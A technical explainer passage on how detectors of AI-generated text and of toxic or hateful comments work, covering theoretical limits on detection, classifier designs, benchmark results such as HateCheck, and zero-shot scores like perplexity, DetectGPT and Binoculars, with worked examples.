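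This second definition leads directly to a limit on detectors. At any fixed threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. Its recall is the probability that the model's text falls in that set, and its false positive rate is the probability that a person's text does. The gap between them can't exceed TV, so:

recall ≤ false positive rate + TV

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC. The curve behind AUROC plots recall against the false positive rate, inside a square with sides of length 1. The inequality puts a triangle in one corner of the square out of reach. Its two short sides have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2, and what remains is:

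AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The next table applies the formula to three distances. It also gives the smallest possible average error when half of all texts are machine-written. Schnell shows that this error is ½(1 − TV).

| TV | Limit on AUROC | Smallest average error | Limit on recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 45% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 25% | 51% |
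| 0.9 | 0.995 | 5% | 91% |

At a distance of 0.9 the limit on AUROC is almost perfect, yet the best detector still gets one text in twenty wrong.

Even the best detector may fall short of the AUROC limit. In the toy world the limit is 0.82, but the best possible ranking of the three replies has an AUROC of about 0.71. Sadasivan and colleagues prove, however, that for any human distribution there is some model distribution for which a detector reaches the limit.

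The theorem holds for any two distributions, regardless of how good language models are. To conclude that detection will get harder, Sadasivan and colleagues also assume that more advanced models imitating human text will have a smaller total variation distance from it. They tested this assumption by training small neural networks to imitate artificial sequences of three tokens, and larger networks came closer to the original distribution. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 with human web text. There are far too many possible texts to calculate the true distance, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The distance again fell as the models grew. But sorting thousands of words into five groups hides most of the ways two texts can differ, so this is weak evidence about GPT-2 and even weaker evidence about the models of 2026.

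### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one sample. For example, someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. If the samples are independent and come from the same source, the distance between the distributions of human and machine collections approaches 1 as the collections grow, however small it is for a single post. The only exception is a model whose distribution exactly matches the human one.

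Suppose that 55% of a model's posts and 45% of people's posts contain some stylistic habit, and that the posts do not differ in any other way. For one post, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, and the best detector is wrong 45% of the time. With 100 independent posts from the same source, the best detector checks whether more than half show the habit, and its error rate falls to about 16%. With 400 posts, it falls to about 2%. TV rises to about 0.69 for 100 posts and about 0.96 for 400.

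According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the number of samples needed for a given AUROC is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text, so halving the distance quadruples the number. If the TV for single posts is 0.01, the detector in the example would need tens of thousands of posts, more than most accounts ever write.

Independence between samples is a strong assumption, because the sentences of an essay share a topic and a style, so the tenth adds less evidence than the first. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a second theorem for dependent text, where more samples are needed as the dependence gets stronger and the dependent groups get larger. Both theorems also assume that all the samples have the same source. If a person writes most of an account's posts and a model writes the rest, collecting more posts doesn't show whether the person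 or the model wrote a particular one.

In one set of experiments, longer passages were easier to classify. The AUROC of a simple classifier rose from 73% to 97% when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. That gain is surprisingly large, because a second independent text would raise 73% to only about 81% if the scores were normally distributed. Some of the gain probably came from the way the training data was rebuilt into pairs. Paraphrasing the machine text lowered performance by about 15%, but performance still improved with length.

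Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results, since Sadasivan and colleagues ask what happens when the distributions move closer together, while Chakraborty and colleagues ask how much evidence can make up for that closeness. Schnell adds that extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, but that without further assumptions the detector's error may not fall to zero.

### What the theorems imply about today's detectors

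The bound limits the best possible detector, and neither theorem describes any actual one. A real detector can fail for many other reasons, so a poor result doesn't show that the distributions overlap.

A detector's recall minus its false positive rate can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the human and machine texts, so a good result sets a lower bound on that distance. Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1 and several general language models on 36,427 documents. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each detected 97% of the fully machine-written texts, with at most one false flag among 9,687 human texts in English. TV between these two collections must therefore be about 0.97 or more. Contrary to prediction, better models have not made detection hopeless for unedited text averaging about 750 words.

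The same reasoning applies to edited text. Pangram's scores separated Karr and colleagues' rewritten abstracts from the 2013–2015 originals with an AUROC of 0.98, which is possible under the bound only if TV is at least 0.8. The rewriting therefore left clear traces in the wording. Pangram still missed 36% of the rewritten abstracts at the threshold of 0.5, largely because of the choice of threshold.

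These distances hold only for the texts that the researchers compared. Schnell points out that human writing has no single distribution, because a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language produce very different prose. Machine-written text has no single distribution either, since it depends on the model, the prompt and any later editing. A model trained to imitate one student could produce text much closer to that student's essays than any two collections in a benchmark are to each other. A moderator can also infer little about the nine-word insult to the council's voters from a high TV for 750-word documents, unless they can find more comments by the same author.

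## How toxicity detectors reach a decision

A toxicity detector can use only the parts of a comment that its features represent. The oldest design represents whether certain words occur, and the newest represents how each word changes the meaning of the others. Newer designs make fewer mistakes, but all of them still, in some form, treat a slur as proof of hate.

### Word lists

A word list flags any comment that contains a listed word. It is fast, and a moderator can see which word caused the flag. Its precision depends heavily on the label. Every tweet in Davidson and colleagues' dataset contained a term from the Hatebase list, and annotators labelled 5% of the tweets hateful and 76% offensive. The list's precision on these tweets is therefore about 5% for hate speech and about 81% for hateful and offensive language combined. If a platform must use a list, Davidson and colleagues recommend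 a short one with few false alarms over a long one that catches more.

### Weighted words

N-gram classifiers replace the list with weights for single words and short runs of words. The phrase "are an idiot" contains three single words, two bigrams ("are an" and "an idiot") and one trigram. Developers often give each n-gram a starting value with TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency:

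TF-IDF = tf × ln(N / df)

Here tf is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the comment, N is the number of comments in the collection, and df is the number of those comments that contain the n-gram. If "you" occurs in 4,000 of 10,000 comments and "idiot" in 50, a single "you" has a value of ln(2.5), or about 0.9, and a single "idiot" has a value of ln(200), or about 5.3. TF-IDF measures how rare an n-gram is, regardless of whether it is rude, so "trombone" would also have a value of 5.3 if it occurred in 50 comments. The classifier can learn only from the labels to give "idiot" a large positive weight and "trombone" a weight near zero.

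For simplicity, this example uses a logistic regression on plain word counts. The bias is −2, "you" has a weight of +0.4, "idiot" has a weight of +2.5, and all other words have a weight of zero. For "You are an idiot", z is −2 + 0.4 + 2.5 = 0.9, which gives a score of 0.71. "You are not an idiot" also scores 0.71, because "not" has a weight of zero.

Giving "not" a negative weight would correct the score for this comment but cause errors on others. The table shows the scores after adding this feature with a weight of −1.5.

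| Comment | Nothing added | "not" | "not an" | "not an idiot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot" | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| "You are not an idiot" | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| "Do not reply, you idiot" | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| "You are not an adult, idiot" | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

Adding the bigram "not an" corrects the classification of the third comment, but the classifier needs the trigram to get all four right at a threshold of 0.5. Even the trigram doesn't help with "You are not a complete idiot". A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million bigrams and a trillion trigrams, and very few of the trigrams occur often enough in any training set for a classifier to learn a reliable weight.

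Character n-grams help a classifier recognize variant spellings. The trigrams of "idiot" are "idi", "dio" and "iot". All three occur in "idiots" and two of them in "idiiot", so a classifier with weights for these trigrams can give a fairly high score to a spelling that was not in its training data. But "idi" also occurs in "Heidi" and "dio" in "radio", so these harmless words can raise the score too.

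### The classifier of Davidson and colleagues

Davidson and colleagues built an elaborate classifier of this kind in 2017. They lowercased each tweet, reduced words to their stems, and extracted all runs of one to three words, weighted by TF-IDF. They added runs of parts of speech (such as an adjective followed by a noun), two readability scores, a sentiment score, and counts of hashtags, mentions, links, words and syllables. After comparing five types of classifier, they chose logistic regression, with a separate model for each of the three labels. Each tweet received the label with the highest probability.

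Overall, the classifier had an F1 of 0.90. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61, which gives an F1 of only 0.51. The overall figure is much higher because three quarters of the tweets were offensive, and the classifier was good at those. It found about 760 of the 1,240 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 960 others as hateful. Davidson and colleagues trained the final model on the entire dataset and then used it to label the same tweets, so even these results may overstate its performance.

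The errors show how much the classifier relied on slurs. The tweets it scored highest for hate tended to contain several racial or homophobic slurs. One tweet it labelled hateful used a homophobic slur to attack somebody else's racism. A tweet claiming that people who were not Anglo-Saxon Protestants had no right to be alive in the United States contained no slur or swear word, and the classifier labelled it neither hateful nor offensive. The classifier also missed a demand to deport Chinese residents and bulldoze Chinatown. That tweet did contain a slur, but a rare one, and a classifier that adds up weights can learn that a word matters only if the word appears often in its training data.

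In some of the disagreements, the classifier correctly flagged hateful tweets that the workers had overlooked, including one that called other people "subhuman trash".

### Fine-tuned encoders

An encoder such as BERT can represent the difference between "an idiot" and "not an idiot" without a separate feature for every phrase. It splits the comment into words and word pieces and looks up a vector for each, which is a list of 768 numbers in the standard version of BERT. At this stage, "idiot" has the same vector in every comment.

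The vectors then pass through 12 layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mix of the others, using weights calculated from the vectors themselves. The layer then applies a non-linear function, which lets the effect of "not" depend on the words around it. A plain sum, as in the toy classifier, would treat "not" the same way wherever it occurred. As a result of the non-linear step, "idiot" leaves the last layer with a different vector in each of the two comments.

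To get a score, developers usually add a marker at the start of the text, whose vector comes to represent the whole comment. *xList-Hate*, for example, which compares several ways of detecting hate speech, uses this design for its encoders: a final linear layer turns the marker's vector into a label, and training adjusts the entire network along with that layer. (*xList-Hate* (2026) also tests prompted language models.)

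Suppose one number in this vector is 1.0 when a comment insults someone and 0.2 when it denies the insult. With a weight of 3.5 and a bias of −2, "You are an idiot" scores 0.82 and "You are not an idiot" scores 0.21. In real vectors, a single number rarely represents insults this clearly. If harmless comments like the second one are rare in the training data, ignoring "not" adds very little to the training loss, so the encoder may not learn to use it.

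### Perspective's multilingual model

BERT has trouble with misspellings, emoji and mixed languages because it breaks words outside its fixed vocabulary into pieces that carry little meaning. The Perspective model described in *A New Generation of Perspective API* needs no such vocabulary because it reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store it. An English letter takes one byte, a Chinese character usually three, and most emoji four.

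At each position in the text, the network scores blocks of one, two, three and four bytes. It converts the four scores into shares that add up to 1 and mixes the blocks in those proportions. It then averages neighbouring positions to shorten the sequence and passes the result to ordinary encoder layers. Training adjusts the block scores along with the rest of the network, so the network learns how to group characters.

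Jigsaw first trained the model to restore missing stretches of text, about 20 bytes long on average. Half of the training text came from the multilingual web and half from a collection of 4.6 billion comments and messages. Jigsaw then fine-tuned the model on 38 million labelled comments, most of them in English. The larger of the two versions has 268 million parameters, the numbers in a network that are adjusted during training.

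On comments in 12 languages, the larger version had an average AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.840 for a multilingual BERT that Jigsaw had pretrained on the same collection of comments. The improvement came from languages other than English, such as Japanese, where the score rose from 0.649 to 0.896. In English, BERT scored slightly higher, at 0.982 compared with 0.977. Jigsaw began using the new model for ten additional languages in December 2021 and kept the older models for the others.

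The model also did well on hateful messages that use emoji, classifying 90.8% of them correctly after further training, compared with 87.9% for an English-only model built for the task. It did poorly on veiled insults, with an AUROC of only 0.607 even after training on examples, where 0.5 is chance. Readers use background knowledge to see what an outwardly polite remark implies, and better handling of characters can't supply that knowledge.

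Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. An insult after that point therefore had no effect on the score.

### Functional tests

A single score on a test set is weak evidence of whether a detector handles negation, since few comments in the set may depend on it. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) used functional testing, a software engineering method that checks each ability separately with cases written for it. They chose the abilities after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate.

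HateCheck has 29 tests with a total of 3,728 cases, averaging about nine words each. Eighteen tests contain hateful cases and eleven contain harmless ones that look similar. Most cases come from templates, such as "I hate" followed by a group's name, and each template is repeated for seven groups. Röttger and colleagues left out jokes and other material on which people disagree about what is hateful. Five annotators checked each case and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93.

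They tested two BERT models, one fine-tuned on Davidson and colleagues' dataset of tweets and the other on about 100,000 tweets from another dataset. They also tested two commercial services, SiftNinja and Perspective. For Perspective, they used the identity attack score from the version available in December 2020. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests.

| Test | Correct answer | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, other tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
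|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless swearing | Not hateful | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Hate with a negation ("[group] lives do not matter") | Hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Slur used as an attack | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
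| Reclaimed slur | Not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| All 3,728 cases | | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

In the two negation tests, Perspective was right on 96.4% of the hateful cases and 3.8% of the harmless ones, so it flagged nearly everything in both. Its decisions apparently depended much more on whether a group's name appeared near words about death or worth than on "no" or "not". SiftNinja's 96.2% on the harmless cases, where hate is negated, doesn't show that it handled negation either, because it flagged only 9% of all the hateful cases. About 69% of the cases in HateCheck are hateful, so a program that called every case hateful would have been more accurate overall than both BERT models.

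Encoders may still be able to represent context despite these failures. Three of the four detectors handled both hateful and harmless swearing reasonably well, and the two BERT models, which have the same architecture, made different mistakes. The one trained on a tweet dataset from Davidson and colleagues correctly classified 89.5% of the reclaimed uses of a form of the N-word as not hateful, while the other classified none correctly. This is probably because the workers who labelled those tweets had marked many everyday uses of the word as offensive instead of hateful.

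*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends most of the tests to ten more languages, but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of these languages have no direct equivalents. Passing a test in either version shows only that the detector lacks one weakness. The test sentences are also short and clear, which makes them easier to classify than what people post. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared detectors on HateCheck and on randomly chosen tweets. The detectors' average precision, which summarizes precision at every level of recall, was 87.2% on HateCheck and 9.4% on the tweets, partly because hateful tweets are rare. Detectors also do better on machine-written hate than on human samples, according to *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026).

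### Detectors that take a written policy

All of the designs described so far have a fixed set of labels. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) lists the categories of five commercial services, and no two lists match. Google's moderation service has categories for finance, politics and religion as well as insults, while the six listed for Perspective all concern rude, abusive or threatening language. A developer of such a service needs newly labelled examples and another round of training to add a rule.

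With a prompted detector, an operator can write the rule instead. The input consists of the policy, the comment and a question, such as whether the comment breaks the policy. The language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the detector can turn the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. Safety classifiers such as Llama Guard work similarly, but their developers also trained them on examples of policy violations. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this design lets whoever writes the prompt choose the definition, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models.

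A model may not follow the policy as its writer intended. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that when researchers gave language models a definition of hate speech that did not mention immigrants, one model stopped counting attacks on immigrants as hateful. The models generally followed the definition's exclusions but did not fully apply it to the groups it included. A short policy that lists protected groups may therefore do harm if the writer meant the list only as examples.

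In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) measured how much a written policy contributes to a model's decisions. They tested two models, Jev and Laya, that take instructions in ordinary language but return a choice with a probability instead of prose. For each of 3,302 sentences, the models had to decide which of 41 parts of Facebook's hate speech policy it broke, if any. With only the written policy, Jev flagged 98% of the violating sentences but gave exactly the right answer for 29% of all sentences. When they added the five most similar sentences from earlier decisions, with their outcomes, Jev gave exactly the right answer for 52%.

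The wording of the policy seems to have mattered less than the examples. In another comparison, Jev received the five earlier decisions and could choose only among the policies that appeared in them. Its accuracy was 51% with or without written descriptions of those policies. Five past decisions can show what moderators treat as a violation, which a general description often doesn't specify.

### Fine-tuned and prompted detectors compared

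Fine-tuned detectors score highest when they have training examples labelled the same way as the test. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, compared the two approaches on 17 English tasks, mostly classifying posts as hateful, offensive or sexist. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on about 650,000 examples from 36 datasets. The scores in the table are mostly F1, averaged over the classes in each task.

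| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 50.4 |
| GPT5-mini, prompted | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned without the tested dataset | 56.4 |
| Best published system for each task | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on all datasets | 70.3 |
| 32-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on all datasets | 71.7 |

The best published system was an encoder on 13 of the 17 tasks, so networks with a few hundred million parameters or fewer still do very well on a task they were trained for. The 4-billion-parameter model beat the published systems on only seven tasks, but it handled all 17 by itself.

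The third row helps explain the gap. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's score by 20 points when the training data included examples from the tested dataset, but by only 6 points when it didn't. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how a particular group of annotators had labelled a particular collection of posts. The prompted models could not learn this because their prompts contained neither examples nor the annotators' guidelines. Edman and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts were probably not the best possible.

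The benefit of fine-tuning did not carry over to other languages. After training only on English data, the 4-billion-parameter model did worse on the multilingual version of HateCheck than it had with prompting alone, and it did especially badly on slurs. It still classified nearly all of the harmless cases correctly, which Edman and colleagues attribute to the harmless text in its pretraining data.

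Very small language models depend heavily on fine-tuning. In *PersonaHate* (2026), Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, had an average F1 of 9.1% before fine-tuning on machine-written examples and 67.4% afterwards. Four encoders already trained to detect toxicity or hate started between 71% and 79% and improved by at most about four points.

Trained detectors lose some of their lead on texts from a dataset they weren't trained on. Mazzoni and Failla compared Jev with Detoxify, the open toxicity classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. On 14,046 tweets labelled offensive or not, the best version of Detoxify was more accurate (81% against 74%), but both had F1 scores of about 66%. On 14,123 posts from HateXplain, Jev had an F1 of 65.5% and Detoxify at most 57%. Hartmann and colleagues note that, according to its documentation, Detoxify scores swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone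 or the intent of the author", so part of the difference may come from what was labelled offensive in each dataset.

Neither design is reliable on a random sample of what people post. In HATEDAY, Perspective had an average precision of 10.1% on English tweets, and Llama 3.1, a prompted model with 8 billion parameters (small even for 2024), had 4.6%. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-5.1 on a larger sample in eight languages. GPT-5.1 found a large share of the hateful tweets, but most of the tweets it flagged were not hateful. Perspective had no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. However, it returns a score, which lets moderators begin with the worst tweets, whereas GPT-5.1 in this test returned only a label.

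Prompted detectors are most useful where no labelled examples exist, such as on a small forum with its own rules, but even there the results are modest. One benchmark has 2,829 pairs of Reddit comments. In each pair, one comment breaks a rule of its community and the other does not, so a program that always answered "no rule broken" would be right half the time. Mazzoni and Failla cite results in which GPT-5.2 was right 55% of the time when given only the comment and the rules, and 58% with the most helpful additional context. A correct answer had to name the broken rule, which is harder than noticing that a comment breaks some rule.

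### Disagreement between models

Two prompted detectors can give different answers to the same comment under the same policy. Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev and Laya identical inputs in the Facebook test. Laya flagged every violating sentence but gave the exact right answer for only 6% of all sentences, while Jev did so for 29%. The five earlier decisions that greatly helped Jev raised Laya's figure only to 16%.

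The disagreement can depend on who the target is. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested models on hateful sentences that were identical except for the group they targeted. Two language models missed attacks on women more often than the same attacks on other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One model also missed attacks on immigrants more often. A platform that switched models could therefore change which groups it protects without changing its policy.

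Instructions that have nothing to do with the policy also affect the result. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) tested four language models that were told to answer as people with 16 personality types. The labels varied with both the model and the assigned personality, even with random variation in the output turned off. On the tweets in Davidson and colleagues' dataset, most combinations of model and personality disagreed with the human labels more than 70% of the time. This may be partly because the models used a broader definition of hate speech than the human labelers did, since a model that called every offensive tweet hateful would disagree with at least 76% of the labels.

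Reclaimed slurs remain difficult for all of these systems. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found no consistent difference between general language models and models built for moderation, while Perspective was among the weakest. Some newer models identified reclaimed uses with reasonable accuracy when asked directly, but still tended to classify the same posts as hateful or toxic. OpenAI's moderation service often gave such posts high scores for harassment and hate.

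## How synthetic-text detectors reach a decision, and which methods the two tasks share

A developer can turn a toxicity detector into a synthetic-text detector without changing its code, by training it on texts labelled "human" and "machine" instead of "toxic" and "not toxic". But the useful features change, and synthetic-text detectors can also use several methods that have no counterpart in toxicity detection.

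### The same classifiers with new labels

Both tasks can use n-gram classifiers. A toxicity classifier gives its largest weights to insults and slurs, while a synthetic-text classifier may give them to harmless words such as "thorough", which some language models use much more often than people do. Word order may matter less for detecting synthetic text than for detecting toxicity. To score "You are not an idiot" correctly, a toxicity detector has to connect "not" with "idiot". Jawahar and colleagues describe an experiment in which classifiers had to infer a generator's settings, such as its size, from its text. A classifier that ignored word order did about as well as neural networks that used it.

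Style features measure habits of writing and mostly ignore the topic. One set, gram2vec, has more than 930 of them, covering punctuation marks, parts of speech, emojis, transition words such as "however" and function words such as "of". Developers feed such features into a logistic regression or a random forest. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that each learn from a random part of the data and then vote. Trees can learn combinations of features, for example that long sentences suggest a machine only when the punctuation is also very regular.

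In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on gram2vec style features, using 610,000 documents by people and 41 language models. On other documents from the same collection, it had an AUROC of 0.82, while a neural network fine-tuned on the same training documents reached 0.998. But the style features separated human and machine text almost perfectly on academic peer reviews, so their value depends heavily on how much the human and machine texts in a collection differ.

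Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, argues that style features are easier to inspect and transfer better to new essay questions, while fine-tuned networks are slightly more accurate on familiar ones. Dugan and colleagues' results partly support this. On a separate test set, the style classifier's AUROC fell by 4 points and the network's by 14, but the network still scored higher (0.86 against 0.78).

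Adapting a fine-tuned encoder from one task to the other requires only a new final layer and new training examples. RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text, is a common choice. However, the encoder has to represent different things for each task. "I know where you live" and "I am aware of your home address" can be the same threat, so a toxicity encoder should produce similar vectors for both. A synthetic-text encoder may need to separate them, because it relies on phrasing as evidence. In longer texts, it can also use the regularity of the sentences and the overall structure, such as a closing paragraph that restates the opening.

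A standard RoBERTa detector is no longer the strongest option. On the EvoBench benchmark, *SPADE* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.84 for RoBERTa, depending on which model family the training text came from. Its own method, which uses soft prompts (trained vectors fed to a language model before the text), scored 0.95 to 0.96.

### How Pangram trains its detector

Pangram, the commercial detector in many of the experiments on machine-written text, is also a transformer trained to classify text. Its developers found that the classifier stopped improving early in training, probably because most examples were too easy. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes their remedy, called hard negative mining. They run the partly trained classifier on a large pool of human texts and collect the ones it wrongly flags as machine-written. Language models then write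 a counterpart to each, called a "mirror". The developers add both the human texts and their mirrors to the training set and retrain the classifier.

Developers of toxicity detectors can also collect comments their detector wrongly flagged and train on them. Mirrors, the machine-written counterparts to human texts, are harder to adapt to toxicity detection. A mirror's label is certain because a machine wrote it, but annotators would still have to judge whether a model's attempt at a toxic counterpart to a harmless comment was toxic.

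The version Pangram (2026) released in January needs at least 75 words, so it could not score the nine-word comment about the council. It divides longer texts into windows and gives each window a score from 0 to 1 and one of four labels, from human-written to AI-generated.

To test what each layer of a later version of its detector represented, Pangram trained a linear classifier on that layer's vectors. Accuracy on unseen texts rose from layer to layer and reached 100% at layer 24. The vectors also clustered by the family of model that had written the text, although the training labels did not include the family. The detector had apparently learned features specific to particular generators as well as features they share.

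Pangram 4 followed in July 2026 and is six times larger than its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916. These figures can't all come from the same test, because those two error rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.996. The AUROC probably comes from a harder set of texts.

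Outside checks support the low false positive rate. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 older web pages, and it flagged two. They also found that it detected only 71% of the machine-written texts in a benchmark of languages other than English.

### How predictable the text is

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Generators usually pick tokens with high probability, and other models trained on similar text tend to assign those tokens high probability too. People choose improbable words more often. A detector can therefore run a text through a scoring model and measure how well the model predicts each token. Researchers call this zero-shot detection because it needs no training on labelled texts, although someone still has to choose the threshold for classifying a text as synthetic.

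The scoring model is rarely the suspected generator, because the necessary probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. Hao used GPT-2, from 2019, to score essays by models as recent as GPT-5.

The predictability of a text is a weak sign of whether it is toxic. "You are an idiot" is easy to predict, while a friendly remark about an odd subject is not. Some prompted toxicity detectors use the probability a language model gives to the answer "yes" or "no", rather than the probability it gives to the comment itself.

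**Perplexity** measures how surprising a text is to the scoring model on average. If the text has n tokens and the model gives token i a probability of pᵢ, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Suppose two emails begin "I am writing to". One continues "ask about the job", and a language model gives these four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or 2.83. The other email continues "ask after your goat", with probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/16. Their product is 1/1,024, so the perplexity is 5.66. A perplexity of 2.83 means that the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 2.83 equally likely words.

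Perplexity can also serve as a feature in an ordinary classifier. Hao calculated it for each whole essay and each sentence, then summarized the sentence scores by their mean, median, extremes and percentiles. These numbers were used to train a gradient boosting classifier, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. The classifier was good at distinguishing human essays from those written by the model whose essays it had been trained on.

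**Token rank** is a word's position in the model's list of predictions. In 2019, Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush built GLTR, a tool that colours each word by its rank: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. Machine-written text tends to be mostly green. With the colours, students' accuracy at spotting it rose from 54% to 72%. A program can replace the colours with an average, where rᵢ is the rank of token i:

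mean log rank = (1/n) Σ ln rᵢ

Suppose the model has five candidate words at every position in the two emails, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The words about the job rank 1, 2, 1 and 2, so their mean log rank is 0.35. The words about the goat rank 1, 3, 2 and 4, so their mean log rank is 0.79.

**Probability curvature** compares a text with similar texts. DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, has another model replace some of the words, typically making 100 altered versions. If P(x) is the scoring model's probability for the original text and x̃ is an altered version, then:

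curvature score = ln P(x) − average of ln P(x̃)

A generator picks words to which it assigns high probability, so most changes make its text less probable. Changes to human text can make it more or less probable. If a machine-written paragraph has a log probability of −40 and its altered versions average −46, the score is the difference, 6. A human paragraph at −60, with altered versions averaging −61, scores 1.

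Scoring 100 versions of every text is slow. Fast-DetectGPT, from Bao and colleagues in 2024, keeps the text as it is and considers which other tokens the model could have chosen at each position:

score = (ln P(x) − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average log probability of the model's own choices, and σ is the standard deviation of those log probabilities. With the five candidates from the email example, μ is −5.20 and σ is 1.46 for four words. The job email has a log probability of −4.16 and scores +0.71, so it is more predictable than the model's average choice. The goat email has a log probability of −6.93 and scores −1.19.

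**Binoculars**, which Hans and colleagues published in 2024, deals with a weakness of perplexity. If someone asks a chatbot for a paragraph about a capybara that studies astrophysics, the result will surprise a scoring model that hasn't seen the request. Binoculars uses two related models and divides the text's log perplexity by the log cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other:

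score = ln perplexity₁(x) / ln cross-perplexity₁,₂(x)

ln cross-perplexity₁,₂(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σᵥ P₁(v) ln P₂(v)

The inner sum runs over every possible token v at position i. In an unusual context, both models spread their predictions over many tokens, so the denominator rises with the numerator. A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text. If both models give the same five probabilities in the email example, the denominator is 1.30. The job email then scores 1.04 / 1.30 = 0.80, and the goat email scores 1.73 / 1.30 = 1.33.

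| Measure | "ask about the job" | "ask after your goat" | Machine-written text tends to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2.83 | 5.66 | Low |
| Mean log rank | 0.35 | 0.79 | Low |
| Fast-DetectGPT | +0.71 | −1.19 | High |
| Binoculars | 0.80 | 1.33 | Low |

All four measures rate the email about the job as more machine-like, but four words prove very little, since people write dull emails too.

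Even on longer texts, detection rates vary with the generator. In Dugan and colleagues' test on peer reviews, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars detected 99% of the reviews by Llama 3.1 but only 35% of those by GPT-4o. Fast-DetectGPT detected 85% and 11%, respectively.

Watermarking differs from all these methods because the developer adds a signal while the model generates text, usually by favouring certain tokens that a matching program can later count.

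Hao also describes how a test centre can record pauses, bursts of typing and revisions, which largely disappear when someone copies a finished essay. If there are only a few essay questions, the centre can also have a model write about 200 answers to each and compare candidates' essays with them.

### The style that post-training adds

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of existing text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it on examples and ratings of good answers, which turns it into a chatbot. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these stages makes the model's text detectable.

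Researchers gave base models and their post-trained versions the openings of scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles written by people. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human one, and removed incoherent output from the base models because it would have been easy to recognize. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. For GPTZero, the figures were 84.5% and 2.9%. Fast-DetectGPT was the only exception to this pattern, and it also wrongly flagged a lot of human text.

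Anand and colleagues found the same shift without a detector. For each word in a text, they measured the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in a large collection of public writing from before 2023. In all five kinds of writing, the average run was longest in the human texts, shorter in the base models' texts and shortest in the post-trained models' texts. They also lowered the flag rates of most post-trained models by removing a single component of the models' internal activity while the models generated text.

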